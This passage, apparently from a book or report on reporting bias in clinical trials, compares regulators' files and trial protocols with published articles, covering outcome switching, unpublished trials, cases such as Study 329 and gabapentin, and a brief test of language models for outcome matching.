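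Rising and colleagues then compared the published trials with the files outcome by outcome. The articles left out 20 of the 43 primary outcomes in the files that did not favour the new drug (47 per cent) and 21 of the 136 others (15 per cent). They also contained 17 primary outcomes that were not in the files, 15 of which favoured the drug. In 99 trials, both the FDA's review and the article stated a conclusion. The two conclusions differed in nine of these trials, and the article's was more favourable each time.

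These differences are smaller than in the antidepressant study, partly because about three quarters of the trials had favourable primary outcomes, so there were fewer unfavourable results to hide. Some of the changes may have had innocent causes. Rising and colleagues note that authors may have changed an outcome or analysis because the FDA had criticised the original. Rising's team had only the FDA's reviews and not the original protocols, so they could not always be sure which outcomes the company had planned.

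*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) compared the regulator's files on 24 trials of eight antipsychotics, which are used to treat schizophrenia, with the published articles. Sixteen trials were positive, and 15 of those were published. Five of the other eight were also published, all presented as positive. The effect size was 0.44 in the files and 0.48 in the journals, an 8 per cent increase that could be due to chance. Turner and colleagues suggest that antipsychotics had less reporting bias than antidepressants because they work better, so more of their trials succeeded and companies needed fewer trials to win approval.

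As a result, the two classes of drug looked more alike in the journals than they were. The effect size for antipsychotics was 16 per cent higher than for antidepressants in the published articles, but 42 per cent higher in the FDA's files.

The 8 per cent figure also does not reflect some of the most important omissions, because it measures only how the drugs compared with placebo. In one unpublished trial of more than 400 patients, ziprasidone beat placebo, so the FDA counted the trial as positive. But haloperidol, a much older drug, beat ziprasidone on four of five rating scales. The plan had included a comparison between the two drugs, but after the trial ended this was changed to a comparison between haloperidol and placebo. The FDA had at first refused to approve ziprasidone, partly because of this trial and partly because the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm.

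The articles about iloperidone left out a similar weakness. The FDA found that the drug did worse than an established antipsychotic in all four trials before its approval. In one trial, the planned main comparison combined patients on 8 and 12 milligrams, and the result was not significant (p = 0.065). The article's abstract gave the significant result for the 12-milligram group alone (p = 0.047). For risperidone, the company published results from the Canadian and American patients in a single trial as two separate articles, which made it look like two successful trials.

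The Pharmaceutical Journal summarises a 2015 comparison of the FDA's files on antidepressants for anxiety disorders with journal articles. Journals published 40 of the 41 positive trials and 9 of the 16 negative ones. The researchers found switched outcomes or spin in six of those nine negative trials. Spin is writing that makes a result look better than it was. The published effect size was 15 per cent too high.

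The following table covers only the trials that were not positive:

| Drugs | Trials | Unpublished | Published in a more favourable form | Published as they were | Inflation of effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 | 32% |
| Antidepressants for anxiety | 16 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| Antipsychotics | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8% |
| Newer antidepressants | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 21% |

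Of the 75 unsuccessful trials, 38 were never published, 24 were published in a more favourable form and 13 were published as unsuccessful. Requiring journal publication of every trial would have dealt with the 38 unpublished trials, but detecting the 24 favourable versions would have required comparing each article with the trial's original plan. Researchers can also make this comparison for trials outside the FDA's files by using public registries.

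### When missing data favour the drug

In *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012) took nine drugs from the same 2001–2002 approvals, found a published review of each and recalculated its meta-analyses with the unpublished results from the FDA's files. Of 41 estimates of the drugs' effectiveness, 19 fell, 19 rose and 3 stayed the same. The researchers had expected the added data to make the drugs look worse, as it would if companies withheld only bad results. The typical fall was 11 per cent and the typical rise 13 per cent. None of the 34 estimates that had significantly favoured the drug lost significance, and four that had not been significant became so. The only estimate of harm showed more harm when the unpublished results were included.

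Adding missing data can raise a drug's estimated benefit as well as lower it, which challenges the idea that one can correct the literature on any drug by cutting the reported benefit by a third. It also suggests that a lot of data go missing for reasons unrelated to whether they favour the drug. Even for a single drug, the antipsychotic aripiprazole, adding the missing data lowered the estimated improvement by 53 per cent on one symptom scale and raised it by 166 per cent on another.

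The result is compatible with Turner's, though, because the two studies measured different things. Turner took whichever result came first in each article, so a switched outcome raised the published average. Hart and colleagues followed one outcome through all the trials, as reviewers normally do. If an article omitted that outcome, the trial added nothing to the published estimate, and a more flattering outcome could not take its place. FDA reviewers classed only 11 of the 42 outcomes as primary, and sponsors have the strongest reason to hide failures on those. The sample was also small, with 41 estimates from only nine drugs. The team dropped 15 other drugs because they found no suitable review.

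So reporting bias distorts the evidence more for some drugs than for others. The distortion is likely to be worst when, as with the older antidepressants, the drug's effect is modest, many trials fail, and readers rely on whichever result each article puts first.

### Reboxetine and Tamiflu

The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments for the country's health system, has looked for reporting bias well beyond psychiatry. Its literature review, *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010), found examples in 40 medical conditions, involving about 50 drugs, operations, diagnostic tests and other interventions. The review collected examples, so its count shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

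The institute found one of the most extreme cases in its own work on reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer sold in Europe. The FDA never approved the drug, so the agency posted no reviews that researchers could compare with the articles, and the institute had to press Pfizer for its data. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients and found that the data on 74 per cent of those patients were unpublished. With all the data included, reboxetine did no better than placebo and worse than SSRIs. The published trials had overstated its advantage over placebo by up to 115 per cent and understated its harms.

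Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu for a flu pandemic. The claim that it prevented serious complications relied heavily on a 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the drug's manufacturer, Roche, most of which had never been published in full. Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues spent years trying to get the full trial reports from Roche and from regulators. In their 2014 review, which used those reports instead of journal articles, they found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, but they found no clear evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

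In both cases, outsiders needed years of pressure to get records that, for an approved antidepressant, they could have downloaded from the FDA's website.

### What the files leave out

The public files are most complete for trials done before a drug's first approval. Companies run many more trials afterwards, perhaps most of those ever done on a drug, and Turner and colleagues note that the posted reviews generally omit them. If a company tested and sold a drug abroad before it approached the FDA, the agency might also never learn of some foreign trials.

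Even a complete file can make a drug look better than it is, because the FDA posts files only for drugs it approved. Ioannidis illustrates this with a drug whose true effect size is 0.20. Companies test it in 40 countries, with five small trials in each, and a country approves it only if its five trials average at least 0.20. About half the countries would approve it, and their files would contain results that were high by chance. If the results of individual trials have a standard deviation of 0.40, the average in those files is about 0.34, even though no trial was hidden from those countries' regulators. Turner measured how much journals inflate effects relative to the files, so the inflation relative to the true effects could be larger.

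The files are also less useful for assessing harms than benefits. Turner's comparisons cover only whether the drugs worked. Su Golder and colleagues reviewed studies of side effects and found that unpublished versions of studies listed more harmful events, and a wider range of them, than the published versions. They caution that researchers may be more likely to publish such a comparison when the difference is large. Some harms are hard to find even in unpublished records. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes how companies recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among patients on antidepressants under labels such as "emotional lability" or "treatment failure", so a search for suicide attempts would have missed these cases.

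Regulators' files sometimes record suspected misconduct that a comparison with articles would miss. In one unpublished aripiprazole trial, the FDA excluded a whole clinic because the agency had disqualified the investigator there, who faced allegations of research misconduct and had a criminal conviction.

The comparisons show that results went missing, but not who was responsible. Turner and colleagues said in 2008 that they could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Other evidence mostly suggests that the trials were never submitted. Rising and colleagues cite surveys in which researchers said they had not sent most of their unpublished studies to a journal. They also cite a study of 1,107 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals, in which significant results did not improve the chance of acceptance. Rejection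 by journals is even less likely to explain the misreported trials, since the authors decided which outcome to put first.

It is harder to tell whether the companies or the doctors who ran their trials were responsible for results going unpublished. Rising and colleagues found no case in which a sponsor had forbidden publication. But one investigator told them that he or she and the company had never both had time to write up the results, and another was still asking the company how to get a trial published.

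## Audits of planned outcomes against reported outcomes

When regulators' files don't cover a trial, researchers look for outcome switching by comparing the published article with the trial's plan. This method works for trials of surgery and counselling as well as drugs, and for university trials as well as company ones. But auditors can't use it to examine unpublished trials, and they often can't find out what an omitted result was.

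### Matching a plan to an article

An auditor first finds out which outcomes the researchers chose before the trial began. The best record is a protocol dated before the first patient enrolled. If none is available, the auditor uses the trial's entry in a public registry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, keeps earlier versions of each entry, so the auditor can read the text as it stood before later edits. The auditor lists every planned outcome, searches the published article and its appendices for each one, and then lists any outcomes in the article that were not in the plan.

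For the knee-pain trial described earlier, the comparison might look like this:

| Plan | Article | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pain at 12 weeks (primary) | Secondary outcome | Demoted |
| Stiffness at 12 weeks (secondary) | Primary outcome | Promoted |
| Walking distance (secondary) | Absent | Missing |
| Stomach bleeding (secondary) | Secondary outcome | Correctly reported |
| Absent | Pain at 6 weeks, with no note that it is new | Silently added |

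The time of measurement is part of an outcome, so pain at six weeks and pain at twelve weeks are different outcomes. If researchers could choose the time point after seeing the data, they would have several chances of finding a benefit.

### Danish protocols and the early registries

Most auditors can use only publicly available plans. But Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, had full access to the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They took the protocols of randomised trials submitted in 1994 and 1995, searched for the resulting articles, and identified 102 published trials with a median of 27 outcomes each.

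They checked whether the articles gave enough numbers for another researcher to include each outcome in a meta-analysis. A remark that walking distance "did not differ significantly" would not be enough. The median trial was missing the necessary numbers for half of its efficacy outcomes and 65 per cent of its harm outcomes. For efficacy, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant outcomes as for others (confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). The odds would differ by about that much if, for example, articles fully reported 71 per cent of significant outcomes and 50 per cent of the others. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times as high (1.8 to 12.0). *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* found the same tendency in all four studies that had examined it, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 4.7.

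Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, 51 (62 per cent) had a major discrepancy between the two. Authors demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and omitted one in 20. They promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12 trials and introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol in 11. Authors did not disclose the changes in any of the articles.

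Chan and colleagues also asked authors whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said they had not, although the protocols and articles showed unreported outcomes in all 42 trials. Some may have forgotten, since the survey came years after the trials, or may not have thought of a minor measurement as an outcome. Either way, reviewers who ask authors what is missing can't rely on the reply. When the team sent authors a list of the missing outcomes, some explained the omissions. For efficacy outcomes, authors gave explanations in 23 trials, and in 7 of these they said that the result had not been significant. Lack of space and lack of clinical importance were equally common answers.

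It is less clear that authors changed primary outcomes to get a better result. Among the 51 trials with discrepancies, the changes favoured significant results in 16, non-significant results in 14 and both in 11. The team couldn't tell in the other 10. Chan and colleagues suggest several reasons why authors might drop a significant result, for example because it favoured the comparison treatment or was a harm.

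Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, used registries instead, which let them study much newer trials. Of 323 trials published in leading journals in 2008, only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before they ended, despite the journals' registration rule. In 46 of these (31 per cent), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The team could tell which way the change went in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result. That looks much more like deliberate selection than the Danish figures do, although the share favouring significance would be only 41 per cent if the other 23 changes had all gone the other way.

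By 2014 there were enough such audits to review. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) reviewed 27 of them in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. The audits covered a median of 65 trials. The median share of trials with a primary-outcome discrepancy was again 31 per cent, and the middle half of the audits ranged from 17 to 45 per cent. In the audits that used only outcomes registered before the trial began, the median was 41 per cent. Researchers who register late can enter the outcome they already intend to publish, so a late entry may hide a switch. But the two medians come from different sets of trials and may differ for other reasons.

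### Five journals in six weeks

All of these audits looked back at old articles. A group at Oxford instead checked trials as they appeared and asked the journals for corrections. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015. One researcher matched the outcomes, a second checked the work, and a senior team member then checked it again. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

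The team judged the articles against CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials that all five journals were listed as endorsing. Under CONSORT, authors should report every planned outcome and disclose and explain any change made after the trial began. The team therefore counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the switch.

Even so, the articles correctly reported only 76 per cent of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added. Nine of the 67 trials needed no correction, and the team wrote to the journals about the other 58.

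| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |

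The last two rows are based on very few trials, and the *BMJ*'s 25 per cent is one primary outcome out of four. The *New England Journal* did well on primary outcomes and badly on secondary ones, perhaps partly because its trials had about 18 planned secondary outcomes each.

Journals published 23 of the 58 letters, seven of them at first only as online comments. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print its 16 letters, by which time many doctors had presumably read the original articles. The *BMJ* formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, the only such correction among the 58.

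The project measured how often authors departed from their plans without saying so, and the letters made no claim about anyone's motives. It did not measure whether the departures made treatments look better, so the 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial show how much freedom authors had to select results, but not how much bias they introduced.

### What counts as switching

Most of the editors and trial authors who replied disagreed with the team, and some of their objections are reasonable. The *Annals* editors, for example, preferred protocols to registry entries, which they said were often outdated, vague or wrong. Registry entries are indeed noisy. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that many edits to them may only change the wording, and its closer look at trials in two diseases suggested that substantive changes affect about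 8 per cent of registered trials. A single mismatch with a registry is therefore weak evidence of selective reporting.

Protocols were often unavailable. Goldacre and colleagues found a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials, and for none of the five in *Annals*. The article on one of those five said the protocol was available on request, but when the team requested it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. For PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from around the same time, in two registries and a protocol. Such discrepancies allow authors to cite whichever set matches their article.

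Editors also argued that changing an outcome can improve a trial. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship." The two sides disagreed less on this point than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Goldacre and colleagues did not object to a well-founded change that the article disclosed. Researchers may find that they cannot measure the planned outcome, or new evidence may show that it was a bad measure. The Oxford team's own paper discloses two outcomes that they added at the end of the project.

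A paper can disclose unfavorable results where readers may miss them. The article on the pooled desvenlafaxine trials reported that each trial had failed individually, but only deep in its results section.

It is harder to decide when an outcome has to be fixed. The PATHWAY-2 researchers replied that they had published their analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. This is a reasonable defence, because someone who can't see which group did better can't choose the outcome that favours the drug. But it holds only if the blinding worked and the dates are right, and readers can't check either unless the article mentions the change, as CONSORT requires for any change made after the trial starts.

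The *Annals* editors also said they had found no inconsistencies that would change how readers should interpret the trials. That may be true of many of the 365 added outcomes, and the audit provides no evidence against it. But the editors made this judgement after seeing the results, and researchers specify outcomes in advance so that nobody has to trust such a judgement. Goldacre and colleagues argued that tolerating harmless switches protects people who switch outcomes to mislead.

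Some objections concerned how the auditors counted outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues' companion paper analyses replies from 20 teams of trial authors, one of which protested that the auditors had treated each time point as a separate outcome. That team's article reported depression and anxiety scores at several visits over two years, and the audit counted 21 undeclared secondary outcomes. A reader might count two outcomes, each measured repeatedly. The average of 5.4 therefore depends heavily on the counting rule, while the figures for primary outcomes depend on it much less.

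Time points can matter a great deal, however. The *New England Journal* said that the Oxford auditors had overlooked a fourth-week result in a hepatitis C trial. That result was for the fourth week of treatment, but the plan called for the fourth week after treatment ended, which tests whether the virus stays away. The journal gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in the audit of this trial, and the auditors rejected all six. Across the whole project, they acknowledged two mistakes in 756 discrepancies.

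The weakest defence, made by both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA*, was that they had no room for every planned outcome, since the articles in both journals reported several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry, but this takes several hours, and few doctors will do it for each article they read.

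Journals prompt some of the additions. In *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018) surveyed 258 authors whose trials had appeared in 18 leading journals. An editor or reviewer had asked 3 per cent to change or clarify the primary outcome, by their own account, but 36 per cent had been asked for extra analyses. Nearly all complied, about half to avoid rejection, and 77 per cent of the resulting articles did not say that the extra analyses were unplanned. Fewer than a third of the invited authors replied, and Chan's survey gives reason for caution about what authors say of their own reporting. Still, these answers suggest that some undeclared outcomes are unrelated to the sponsor.

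### Matching outcomes with language models

Journals might check every trial if the work took minutes instead of hours. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small, freely available language models could match planned outcomes to reported ones. They gave the models 2,496 pairs that a person had labelled as the same or different. Such matching requires judgement. The annotator accepted "glycaemic control" as a report of the blood-sugar measure HbA1c, but rejected "systolic BP" as a report of "blood pressure" because it covers only part of the planned outcome.

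The best method, a majority vote of three models, was right about 90 per cent of the time, but calling every pair different would have been right 79 per cent of the time. The published error rates imply that the vote accepted about 135 false matches and missed about 110 real ones. In an audit, a false match would hide a switch, and a missed match could lead the auditor to accuse authors of a switch they hadn't made. An older kind of language model, trained for this task, had scored higher in earlier work, though on an easier version of the data.

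The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the much larger systems of 2026 could do. Ajdovec and colleagues suggest trying more capable models and having them read whole reports. Their test used outcomes that had already been extracted, whereas a human auditor first has to find them in protocols and old registry entries. More than half of the models' explanations of their decisions were useful, but about one in ten contained invented material, so a person would still have to check any accusation before sending it to a journal.

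### Do sponsored trials switch more often?

Most audits that compared funders have not found more discrepancies in company-funded trials than in others, although one might expect more if outcome switching explains much of the funding effect. Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 audits, nine of which compared funders. Eight of those found no significant difference, and the ninth found fewer discrepancies in company-funded trials.

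Chan and colleagues found no significant link between funding and the bias towards reporting significant outcomes. Their figures imply that 31 of the 56 trials funded entirely by companies (55 per cent) had a major discrepancy in primary outcomes, compared with 20 of the other 46 (43 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Outcome switching also occurs in trials without company money. Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, audited trials that a Canadian government agency had funded after rigorous peer review. Primary outcomes differed between protocol and article in 40 per cent of them, and statistically significant efficacy outcomes were more likely to be fully reported than nonsignificant ones.

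*Selective outcome reporting across psychopharmacotherapy randomized controlled trials* compared the registry entries and articles of 151 psychiatric drug trials. The odds of an irregularity in a primary outcome were 5.3 times as high in trials without industry funding. That ratio is very uncertain because only 21 trials (14 per cent) had an irregularity, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are mainly responsible for switching. Researchers also gained little from adding primary outcomes, because 64 per cent of the added outcomes were positive, compared with 75 per cent of the planned ones.

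Most audits are too small, which partly explains the null results. Suppose company-funded trials switched primary outcomes 45 per cent of the time and others 30 per cent. An audit of 65 trials, about half from each group, would find a significant difference only about one time in four. But low power can't explain why some audits found less switching in company-funded trials. Companies may keep better records than university researchers because they have regulatory staff and know that an agency will read the protocol.

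A count of discrepancies could also miss differences in which outcomes sponsors switch. A university team that carelessly drops three minor outcomes has more discrepancies than a company that replaces one failed primary outcome, though the company's change misleads readers more. There is some evidence of this kind of selective behaviour. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* (Dwan and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of subgroup results, which cover only some of a trial's patients, such as the women or the over-65s. A favourable subgroup is more useful to a sponsor when the main result has failed, and in company-funded trials the odds of reporting subgroups were three times as high when the primary outcome was not significant as when it was (confidence interval 1.56 to 5.76).

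*Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials were more likely to report a significant primary outcome if the outcome had changed, and also if a company had funded the trial. However, the researchers did not check whether the changed outcome was the significant one, and some of the changes may have been only rewording.

Current evidence suggests that medical researchers in general switch outcomes, and that sponsors do too. The practice can still contribute to the funding effect if sponsors use it more deliberately than other researchers, but testing that requires the results that the articles left out.

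### Gabapentin

Lawsuits over gabapentin made some of those results available. Parke-Davis and later Pfizer sold the drug for epilepsy and also ran trials of it for migraine, bipolar disorder and pain, uses the FDA had not approved. In *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (2009), Vedula and colleagues compared the companies' internal documents on 20 of these trials with the published articles.

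The companies had published 12 of the 20 trials. In eight of the 12, the primary outcome in the article differed from the one in the protocol. The protocols of the published trials named 21 primary outcomes. The articles left out six of these and reported four as secondary outcomes. Of the 28 primary outcomes named in the articles, 12 did not appear in the protocols.

An audit with access to the protocols could have found all of that, but the internal papers also included the results for the planned outcomes. Whenever the planned primary outcome had not been significant, the company either did not publish the trial in full or published it with a different primary outcome. Eight of the published trials reported a significant benefit from gabapentin, and five of those used a different primary outcome from the one planned. The switches therefore had a clear direction, unlike those in the Danish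 audit. These trials tested one drug for uses that became the subject of litigation, so they can't show how often sponsors behave this way.

### Study 329

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents. The trial assigned 275 patients to paroxetine, placebo or an older antidepressant. The protocol named two primary outcomes, both based on a standard depression scale. One was the average fall in patients' scores, and the other was the share of patients who responded to treatment, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or lower.

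By that definition, 67 per cent of patients responded on paroxetine and 55 per cent on placebo, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.11). If only patients with final scores of 8 or lower are counted, the figures are 63 and 46 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.02). The abstract of the 2001 article reported this second measure and three other favourable ones, and concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated. Both definitions use the same patients, scale and week, so an auditor who matched outcomes loosely would probably treat them as the same outcome.

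Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, later counted 27 outcomes that the company had tested. Four were significant, none of them among the eight efficacy outcomes in the protocol. By the earlier many-outcomes calculation, a useless drug would produce about 0.7 favourable results in 27 tests on average. Four is well above that, but these four outcomes measured much the same thing.

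In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the company's patient data according to the original protocol and found no significant benefit on any planned outcome. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among the patients on paroxetine, some of which the 2001 article had labelled "emotional lability".

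Study 329's original authors rejected the charge of misreporting, saying they had chosen the additional outcomes before anyone broke the blind. The PATHWAY-2 researchers made the same defence. Study 329 began in 1994, six years before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so no public registry entry exists to confirm or refute the Study 329 authors' claim.

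## Follow-up of completed trials that were never reported

An audit of outcomes checks published articles, so it cannot detect a trial that never produced one. To find those trials, researchers start with a full list of trials, wait until the results should have appeared, and count how many have reported any. These counts show that every kind of sponsor leaves many trials unreported. The results differ on whether companies do worse than universities, largely because some researchers look for journal articles and others look for results posted in a registry.

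### Tracing each trial on the list

Researchers start with a list of trials from an ethics committee, which has to approve a trial before patients enrol, or from a public registry. They remove the trials that are still running and allow time for writing up, often at least two years. They check each registry entry for a link to an article, then search databases for the trial's registration number, the treatment, the disease and the investigator's name. If they still find nothing, they may email the investigator.

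Registries miss some trials. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* cites a study of 326 trials that ethics committees in four countries approved in 2012. About 6 per cent were never registered, and the unpublished trials were more likely to be unregistered. Some researchers also register a trial only when they are about to publish it, which makes the publication rate look too high.

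The search method can affect how many trials appear unreported. A French monitoring website that automatically checks registered trials for results found them for only 10 of the 93 studies sponsored by Rennes University Hospital. For *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, researchers searched by hand for results from the same 93 studies and contacted the lead investigators. They found the main results of 36 studies and secondary results of another 18.

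*A systematic review of the processes used to link clinical trial registrations to their published results* covers 43 follow-ups of registry entries. The share of entries with a published article ranged from 4 to 76 per cent, with a median of 47 per cent. Because the share varies so much between follow-ups, it makes sense to compare companies with universities only within the same follow-up.

### Which sponsors report more of their trials

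Ross, Mulvey and colleagues (2009), in *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov*, searched for journal articles on a random sample of 677 completed trials and found them for 46 per cent. Florence Bourgeois and colleagues, in *Outcome reporting among drug trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2010), followed 546 trials of five kinds of drug, including antidepressants and cholesterol-lowering drugs. Two thirds had published results, though many took more than two years to appear.

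Small pilot studies might explain some of the missing articles, so Jones, Handler and colleagues (2013), in *Non-publication of large randomized clinical trials*, counted only trials with at least 500 participants. They also excluded trials registered more than a month after enrolment began. Of the 585 trials, 171 still had no article almost four years or more after they ended. Those 171 trials had about 300,000 participants, according to their registry entries. The team then checked whether the registry held any results for them.

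Chen, Desai and colleagues (2016), in *Publication and reporting of clinical trial results*, looked for both articles and registry results from 4,347 trials led by researchers at 51 American academic medical centres. They did not include company trials for comparison, but their results show how much the reporting rate can change with the definition of "reported".

New reporting rules led researchers to count unreported trials using registries alone. The European Commission requires sponsors to post the results of most drug trials on the EU's register within a year of the trial's end. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) checked all 7,274 trials whose results were clearly due.

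| Count | What counts as reported | Company trials reported | Other trials reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Journal article | 40% | 56% (nonprofit), 47% (government) |
| Bourgeois and colleagues | Publication within two years | 32% | 56% (nonprofit, no company money) |
| Jones and colleagues | Journal article | 68% | 82% |
| Jones and colleagues | Article or registry results | 76% | 82% |
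| Chen and colleagues | Journal article | – | 57% (academic) |
| Chen and colleagues | Registry results | – | 27% (academic) |
| Chen and colleagues | Article or registry results | – | 67% (academic) |
| Goldacre and colleagues | Registry results | 68% | 11% |

Companies published their trials in journals less often than nonprofit sponsors did in all three counts that compared them, but reported results far more often in the EU register. Both findings can be true because companies sometimes post results in a registry without publishing an article. Of the 171 large trials without an article, 38 had results in the registry, and companies had funded all 38. Counting these as reported shrinks the gap between company-funded and other trials from 14 percentage points to 6, and a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

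The journal counts may also overstate how many company trials are never reported. In Ross and colleagues' sample, 61 per cent of the trials that ended before 2004 had been published, compared with 42 per cent of those that ended in 2005, so some of the missing trials were probably just late. Nearly half the entries gave no end date. Company trials were more likely to lack one, so some of them may have had less than two years to be published. Publication also varied widely between companies, with Merck having published 13 of its 14 trials and Novartis 7 of its 27.

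Registry counts have the opposite weakness. A university trial that appeared in a leading journal still counts as unreported if nobody posted its results, so the 11 per cent in the EU register does not mean that the results of the other 89 per cent were secret. Posting results also does not guarantee that doctors will read about them. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 300 randomly chosen, mostly company-funded drug trials with results in the American registry and found no journal article for 78 of them.

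Companies also report results more often than other sponsors under American law, although the gap is smaller. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due in the registry by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64 per cent of them, including 41 per cent that were posted on time. After adjustment for other features of the trials, companies had 1.62 times the odds of posting results at all, and 3.08 times the odds of posting them on time, compared with universities and other non-government sponsors. US government agencies had the worst record, with 31 per cent posted on time.

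Much of the companies' lead probably comes from having staff who handle such filings. In the EU register, the sponsors with the most trials had posted results for 78 per cent of them, and those with the fewest had posted 18 per cent. Size also made a large difference in the American count, even after adjusting for the type of sponsor. A university may have hundreds of researchers who each run a single trial and have to learn the rules. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raises the concern that European universities are improving their reporting only for the minority of their trials that EU law covers.

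More recent counts mostly cover a single field or a group of universities, and companies do not do better in all of them. In *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site*, which covers 864 trials of the kind usually run after a drug's approval, companies published a larger share of their trials than other sponsors did, and published them sooner. Figures in *Current landscape of dyslipidemia-related randomized clinical trials* imply that 27 per cent of company-funded trials on cholesterol and other blood fats had a published article, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* found results for only 30 per cent of 357 trials, and the odds of publication were about half as high when the main sponsor was a medical centre.

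However, *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* found no significant difference between funders. For acid reflux and hiatus hernia, *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials* found articles on 64 per cent of trials with outside funding and 79 per cent of those with internal funding or none. Some, but not all, of the outside funders were companies.

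Some universities have become much better at reporting trial results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, Stanford posted results in the American registry within two years for 3 per cent of its trials that finished between 2007 and 2010, and for 39 per cent of those that finished between 2014 and 2017. The figure for the University of California, Los Angeles, rose from 6 to 30 per cent.

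### When missing trials bias the evidence

Bias depends on the results of the unreported trials, so none of these rates measures it. Suppose a university and a company each finish 100 trials. In both sets, 60 trials have an average effect size of 0.30 and the other 40 average 0.05, so the average for all 100 is 0.20.

The university's researchers are disorganised and publish half their trials, chosen in effect at random. Their published average is still about 0.20. Using half the data makes the confidence interval about 40 per cent wider but doesn't bias the estimate. The company leaves only 20 per cent of its trials unpublished, but its published average is 0.24 because it publishes all 60 of its better trials and only 20 of the other 40.

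The general rule is

distortion = u × (P − M)

Missing trials distort the average effect by u × (P − M), where u is the share of trials that are missing, P is the average effect in the published trials and M is the average effect in the missing ones. For the company, the distortion is 0.20 × (0.2375 − 0.05), or about 0.04. For the university, P and M are equal, so the distortion is zero however many trials are missing. While u can be estimated from the follow-up counts, the difference between P and M requires another source, such as the regulators' files on antidepressants.

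*Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* combines four follow-ups that compared publication of approved studies with significant and non-significant results. The odds of publication were 2.8 times as high for studies with significant results (confidence interval 2.2 to 3.5), and the four follow-ups agreed closely. At that ratio, if journals published half of the non-significant studies, they would publish 74 per cent of the significant ones. If half of all studies in a field had significant results, 60 per cent of the published studies would then have them.

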